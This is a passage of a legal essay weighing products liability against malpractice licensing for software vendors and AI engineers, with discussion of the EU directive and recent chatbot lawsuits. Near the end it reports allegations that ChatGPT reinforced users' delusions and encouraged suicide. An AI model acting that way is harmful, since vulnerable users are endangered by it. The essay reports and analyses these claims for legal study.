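Musser includes Sharma and Zipursky in this criticism because they discussed only cyberattacks. They could easily fix that omission, since products liability ordinarily covers products that fail by themselves. Hacking is harder because courts are reluctant to make one party pay for enabling another's wrongdoing, as Zipursky himself documented in a 2009 article with John Goldberg. For example, courts have refused to hold manufacturers liable when a criminal poisoned Tylenol capsules or terrorists made a bomb from fertiliser. A statute based on the October proposal would therefore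 need to state clearly that a hacker's crime does not excuse the vendor.

Musser also argues that the design-defect test turns into a review of the vendor's process. Once someone finds a bug, fixing it is usually cheap, so a safer design nearly always exists in hindsight, and the two sides mainly dispute how hard the vendor should have looked. In the invented case, replacing the component might cost almost nothing, and they would argue about the $200,000 scan.

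The objection is weaker for memory errors. A vendor can prevent them in new code by choosing a language such as Rust, which is a design choice in the ordinary sense. A court could judge that choice without asking how many hours the vendor spent testing.

Musser prefers to judge developers by a malpractice standard, meaning the accepted practice of their profession. The law already lets clients sue professionals over financial losses, partly because clients cannot inspect the work. It mostly does not let strangers sue, and Musser would keep that limit for software.

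The limit is there because the possible damages are so large. Musser (2025), in *The Problem of Liability Overexposure for Software*, notes that CrowdStrike has about a fifth of the market for software that protects individual computers. Bankrupting it could leave customers with less protection. The Solarium Commission proposed capping damages at 15 percent of a vendor's annual revenue. But if the cap applied to each lawsuit separately, 425 large customers could together recover up to 6,375 percent of annual revenue. If it applied to the total, the first customers to win would take the money and the rest might get nothing. Musser suggests letting only direct customers sue, or letting the vendor move all claims into a single class action that divides a fixed share of its profits.

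If only direct customers could sue, the hospitals in the invented case would recover their losses, but patients with stolen records would not, even though they had no say in choosing the software. That is a serious drawback, but Sharma and Zipursky's proposal still needs some limit of this kind. If the economic loss rule were relaxed without one, a single mistake could put a vendor out of business.

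### The European version

The European Union has already chosen products liability. Its 2024 directive treats software and AI as products and holds their makers strictly liable for defects, as Lubin explains. The directive gives member states until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law and applies only to products that reach the market after that date. As of early December 2026, it therefore offers no evidence of how strict liability works for software.

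The directive makes two of the changes that Sharma and Zipursky wanted by treating software as a product and stopping companies from avoiding liability by contract. It does much less about financial loss. Individuals can claim for injury, damaged property and the loss of data they do not use for work, but businesses cannot claim for lost income. A European hospital with a broken billing system would still have to rely on its contract or national law.

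EU lawmakers are also divided over whether to bring back separate liability rules for AI, Stanciuc reported in October (*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, 2026).

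## Applying the argument to AI developers

Eight weeks after she and Zipursky proposed products liability for software, Sharma proposed malpractice liability for AI engineers. Her Lawfare article *Setting a Higher Bar* (2023) argues that they should become a licensed profession, like doctors, and that an engineer, instead of a company, should answer in court for bad work.

Sharma keeps two of her ideas about software when she turns to AI. She had wanted vendors to pay for insecure code because they choose what goes into a product and can check it. For AI, she again looks for whoever has "the most control over, and expertise about, how AI is actually built", and decides that this is the engineer. She also keeps the reasoning behind secure by design, arguing that safety has to come early because users can get around safeguards that a company adds to a finished model.

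In *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), the law review article that sets out the proposal, Sharma gives the example of AI tools for COVID-19. Developers produced hundreds of them within months, some in four weeks, and hospitals used them on patients. Reviewers later found basic errors in how the developers had trained and tested them. Sharma slightly overstates the findings when she reports that none of the tools was ready for real patients. In one study she cites, reviewers rejected all 62 models they examined, but in another, which covered 731 models, reviewers found five that predicted patients' outcomes adequately. Still, the errors arose during development, and a hospital could not easily have spotted them.

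### "Too little too late"

In the December article, Sharma dismissed company liability for unsafe AI products as "too little too late". She argued that consumers have to wait until somebody gets hurt and then prove what went wrong inside a system that nobody can readily inspect.

The complaint that product suits come only after an injury is weak, because malpractice suits do too. Sharma expects the threat of malpractice suits to make engineers careful beforehand, but the threat of product suits gives companies the same motive. The licensing in her plan, with its training and rules of practice, does apply before any injury.

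Her point about proof explains more of the change. The test she chose with Zipursky depends on whether the maker could have used a safer design. In a later interview published by Fordham University, she said this is very hard to show for AI. A vendor can replace one bad component in a billing program, but retraining a chatbot to fix one answer may change thousands of others. However, this is less of an obstacle than she described. Sharkey (2024) notes in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* that few courts have adopted the strict version of this requirement. Most weigh a design's risks against its benefits in some form.

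The 2025 article gives a fuller list of obstacles to lawsuits over AI. Victims may never learn that an AI system harmed them. Federal courts require a concrete injury, which rules out many claims about privacy, bias or subtle manipulation. Plaintiffs will find it hard to prove that a system gave a wrong answer when no right answer exists. Defendants may also invoke Section 230, a 1996 law that protects online services from many claims over what other people post. Criminal law is even less promising, because a prosecutor has to prove a guilty mind, and an engineer guides a model's training without dictating what it will do.

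These obstacles matter for small, scattered harms, but much less when somebody dies. The limit on injuries applies in federal courts, and many tort claims go to state courts. Sharma also says that malpractice claims would bypass Section 230, but a state cannot avoid a federal immunity by renaming the claim, so Congress would probably have to write an exception to Section 230 into the licensing law.

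By 2025 she had softened her view of the alternatives, calling litigation and regulation insufficient "on their own", though vital to a complete solution. That leaves room for company liability alongside malpractice. In a hypothetical case, a company sells hospitals an AI tool that flags emergency patients who may have sepsis. Its engineers trained the tool only on adults' records, and the tool misses sepsis in a child, who suffers brain damage. The child's family could sue the engineer who approved the tool and, separately, the company that sold it. If most competent engineers would have accepted those records, the claim against the engineer would fail. The company would still have to pay if the tool was unreasonably dangerous for children.

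In medicine, a patient can already sue both a surgeon and the maker of a faulty implant. But as Sharkey explains, courts have long exempted professional services, including engineering, from strict products liability. An AI company could therefore argue that its licensed engineers provide a service and that their model is not a product. A legislator who wanted to allow both kinds of suit over AI would have to rule out that argument.

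### How a malpractice suit would work

The family first has to show that the engineer owed the child a duty. That should be easy because the injury is physical. Choi (2024) observes in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* that defendants in negligence cases rarely dispute that they owed a duty.

A duty is harder to establish when the plaintiff is a stranger who has lost only money. Sharma argues that courts came to let strangers sue professionals for such losses, and that a professional cannot disclaim this liability by contract. Choi adds that the economic loss rule does not apply to malpractice. If both are right, malpractice suits would avoid the two obstacles that defeat most suits over insecure code, disclaimers and the economic loss rule. But Sharma's reading of the law is generous to plaintiffs. Two of the three decisions she relies on are Californian, and Musser, who proposed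 a malpractice test for ordinary software, thinks the law mostly bars strangers from suing.

Both sides then call AI engineers as expert witnesses. The jury in a malpractice case has to respect accepted practice, whereas in an ordinary negligence case it can hear what the industry usually does and ignore it. An engineer who followed a minority approach is not liable for malpractice if responsible specialists support that approach. A bad result does not by itself prove that the engineer was careless. Sharma compares this to a patient whose broken thigh bone heals short, where the jury cannot assume that the surgeon was careless. In the sepsis case, the experts would argue about whether a competent engineer would train a hospital tool without any children's records. Choi thinks some practices are so plainly unacceptable that a jury could condemn them without expert help.

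The family must also connect the mistake to the missed diagnosis. Sharma proposes that the profession require engineers to document their decisions, as doctors document consultations. Such records might show that somebody noticed the gap in the data and went ahead anyway. They would help less in showing whether a tool trained on better data would have caught this child's condition. Finding that out might require retraining the tool and running her records through it.

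Few engineers could pay for a lifetime of care, so the family needs an insurer to cover it. Sharma expects employers to buy malpractice insurance, as hospitals do for doctors, and thinks AI engineers are scarce enough to insist on it. Choi points out that nobody yet sells such a policy and that insurers would have to experiment with the price. Employer-paid insurance also removes much of the personal threat of being sued, so the engineer would mainly fear losing the licence.

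Sharma considers a mandatory licence essential because she thinks courts will otherwise refuse to apply the professional standard. Choi is not convinced that it is essential. Sharma's licence would cover people who build commercial AI but not academic research or volunteer open-source work, which is consistent with her earlier defence of open-source maintainers.

### Whether engineers control the result

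One objection is that executives, not engineers, decide what a company builds and when it releases it. Sharma replies that executives lack the expertise to know what is feasible or wise. She compares them to hospital administrators, who set budgets but cannot order a doctor to see twice as many patients if that would mean malpractice. An engineer who could lose a licence could likewise refuse a dangerous deadline, and an employer that insisted on it would risk liability.

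This works when the profession has a clear rule to point to. It works less well for the decisions that Sharma herself describes as most damaging. Google built a facial recognition product and held it back as too dangerous, and then smaller companies released their own. After ChatGPT appeared, large companies released technology that they had been withholding, and companies across the industry cut their safety and ethics teams. These were mostly business decisions. People who sue seem to see it that way too. Florida's attorney general has sued Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, along with the company, according to Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*

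Sharma's proposal assumes that people make the engineering decisions. This suggests a further problem with AI-written code, though the inference is not hers. If an AI system writes the code, picks the data and runs the tests, there may be no engineer who made the mistake that injured the child.

Sharma's proposal contains a partial answer. In 1981, a walkway at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City collapsed and killed 114 people. One engineer argued that somebody else was responsible for the faulty part. A professional committee disagreed, and held that the engineer whose seal approves the final design is responsible for all of it. Sharma would apply the same rule to AI products, so the engineer who approves a product would be responsible for all of it, whether a colleague or a machine did the work.

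But approval means little if the engineer cannot check what she is approving. A million lines from an AI system are no easier to read than the borrowed code that Sharma and Meyers thought no developer should have to review. If engineers generally let one AI system check another's work, that could become the accepted practice, and an engineer who followed it would not be liable. Companies might also pay somebody just to sign. Sharma's principle that responsibility should follow knowledge and control would then favor holding the company responsible, because it decides how much of the work to hand over and how much checking to pay for. A product defect claim would be unaffected, because the family would not have to show who wrote the code.

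### Who writes the standard

The malpractice test also gives accepted practice much more weight than Sharma had wanted for software. Following the profession's standards would be close to a complete defence, which she and Zipursky had rejected for software vendors two months earlier.

Sharma answers that a profession is different from an industry. Independent engineers would write the rules, and engineers could defy a boss more easily because they would keep their licences if they changed employers. That could happen, but at first many of the people qualified to write the rules would work for the companies with the most at stake.

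Sharma also disagrees with critics who say that AI is too young to have standards. She points to basic statistics, methods for finding bias in data, and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. She adds that professional standards always start crude, and that a malpractice test tolerates several schools of thought. But her evidence is uneven. The 2023 article offers red-teaming as an example of an existing standard, while a footnote in the 2025 article calls it "untested" and criticises the government for requiring it. Choi notes that NIST acknowledges in its AI risk framework that there is no consensus on how to measure risk reliably. Without that consensus, a malpractice test that tolerates disagreement protects honest engineers but also makes it hard for an injured person to win.

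Sharma takes the risk of professional self-protection most seriously. She concedes that some licensing is absurd, with cosmetologists needing on average ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians. Medical boards are short of money and discipline too few doctors, and doctors have used their control of boards to limit competition. To avoid these problems, she would fund the AI board properly, give half its seats to people who do not practise AI engineering, and perhaps let the Federal Trade Commission enforce the standards.

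These changes would help, but giving more enforcement to outsiders and federal agencies would make her proposal more dependent on the government. She prefers a profession to a regulator largely because the government cannot hire enough experts or keep up with the technology.

It is also unclear why engineers would agree to licensing. Sharma told Fordham University that doctors resisted it until a wave of lawsuits changed their minds, and she predicts the same for AI. But patients were suing the doctors themselves. If people injured by AI mostly sue companies, engineers have less reason to want a licence. She also said of the paper, "My goal was provocation," so it may be unfair to treat every detail as a finished plan. She does not appear to have revised her view of AI liability in print since, and her faculty profile still presents the article as a call to professionalise AI engineers.

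### Sharkey, Choi and Geistfeld

Sharma moderated a panel on AI and traditional legal doctrines with Sharkey, Choi and Katrina Geddes, a researcher at NYU and Cornell Tech. Lawfare released the recording in December 2024 as *Old Laws, New Tech*. Sharkey and Choi both hold different views from hers.

Sharkey would keep the focus on the product. Sharkey thinks courts should decide whether an AI system is a product by asking whether it is mass-produced and could harm many people, instead of whether it is a physical thing. On that view, ChatGPT is a product, while a system tailored to one law firm may be closer to a service.

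Sharkey also answers the objection that product suits come too late. Drug companies face safety review before they sell a drug and lawsuits afterward, and the lawsuits reveal risks that the reviewers missed. Sharkey wants the same combination for AI, with lawsuits filling the gap until regulators know enough to write good rules. Sharma doubts that regulators will ever know enough, and this is perhaps their main disagreement.

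They also disagree about how much AI's opacity matters in court. In *Untangling AI Liability*, published in February 2026, Kenneth Abraham and Sharkey argued that courts can often judge whether a defendant behaved reasonably or a design was defective without knowing how the AI reached its decision. That weakens Sharma's argument about proof, though more for a car crash than for subtly biased advice. The paper also moves away from treating all AI as a product. Abraham and Sharkey now expect different uses of AI to need different rules, including negligence and strict liability.

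Choi's view is closer to Sharma's. Choi objects that products liability lets engineers distance themselves from the harm they cause, and considers a professional standard arguably the best fit while practices are changing fast. Yet in *AI Malpractice* (2024), Choi recommended strict liability for the immediate term, partly because society did not yet depend on AI and so would lose little if its use were discouraged. That is harder to argue now. Choi expected courts to move later to malpractice where experts disagree, and to ordinary negligence where they agree. In the Lawfare essay, Choi made fault the starting point but still thought strict liability made sense for anyone who believes AI is not ready for release.

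Sharkey and Choi disagree about the original developer's liability when somebody else retrains a model. Choi thinks the retraining gives the developer a better argument that the harm was unforeseeable. Sharkey relies on a Supreme Court case in which a turbine maker could be liable for failing to warn, even though other companies had added the asbestos parts. By analogy, a company that learns people are retraining its image generator on child abuse material may have to add safeguards. Sharkey's rule puts more pressure on developers to watch what happens after release, whereas Sharma's would do so only if the profession's standards required it.

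Mark Geistfeld, who leads the American Law Institute's AI liability project that Sharma advises, raised a different problem in July 2026. The institute's 1998 restatement defines a manufacturing defect, the kind that still brings strict liability, as a departure from the product's intended design. An airbag has a definite design because it is meant to inflate under certain physical conditions, but an AI safety feature often has only a goal, such as "do not crash". Every crash departs from that goal, so a company could be strictly liable each time the feature fails, however well the feature was designed, and might face less liability if it had never added the feature.

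Geistfeld would return to an older test, under which a product is defective if it performs more dangerously than consumers expect. Consumers who have been adequately warned do not expect perfection, so a failure is not automatically a defect. This resembles Sharma's view that a bad outcome does not prove malpractice, but Geistfeld's test protects companies that warn their customers rather than engineers who follow good practice. A warning does little for a pedestrian who never saw it, so courts would have to decide whose expectations count.

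### Whether a chatbot is a product

Courts have begun to address the question Sharkey raised. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother blamed the design of a chatbot app for her son's death. The company argued that the app was a service. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let the design-defect claims go ahead.

Lawyers disagree about how much the judge decided. McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) write that the court accepted the app as a product because the alleged harm came from its design. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the question as still open. The case settled before anyone had to prove a defect. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), writing from the defendants' side, cautions that judges tend to let sympathetic plaintiffs' cases proceed and leave the hard legal questions for appeal.

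A jury went further in March 2026, but in a case about social media. It found against Meta in a suit by a 20-year-old California woman who claimed that features such as infinite scroll had caused her addiction and depression. In *Built to Blame*, Green and Hahm (2026) see this as a jury applying product liability logic to an algorithm, but they also describe the theory as negligent design. The verdict is therefore weak evidence that courts will hold AI companies strictly liable.

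In February 2026, a California state court coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI, the National Law Review reports. The plaintiffs say that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and encouraged suicide, and that OpenAI rushed it out without adequate safety tests. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general and five sets of private plaintiffs filed new complaints against the company in one week in October. OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. The company argues that ChatGPT cannot be a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

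If OpenAI wins that argument, plaintiffs will have to rely more on what its people did, which is closer to the kind of case Sharma wants. The insurer Nippon Life is already trying a version of this. It sued OpenAI in March 2026, claiming that ChatGPT had practised law without a licence by helping someone conduct a lawsuit. Green and Hahm read the complaint as holding OpenAI to the duties of a professional, though the profession is law and the defendant is still the company.
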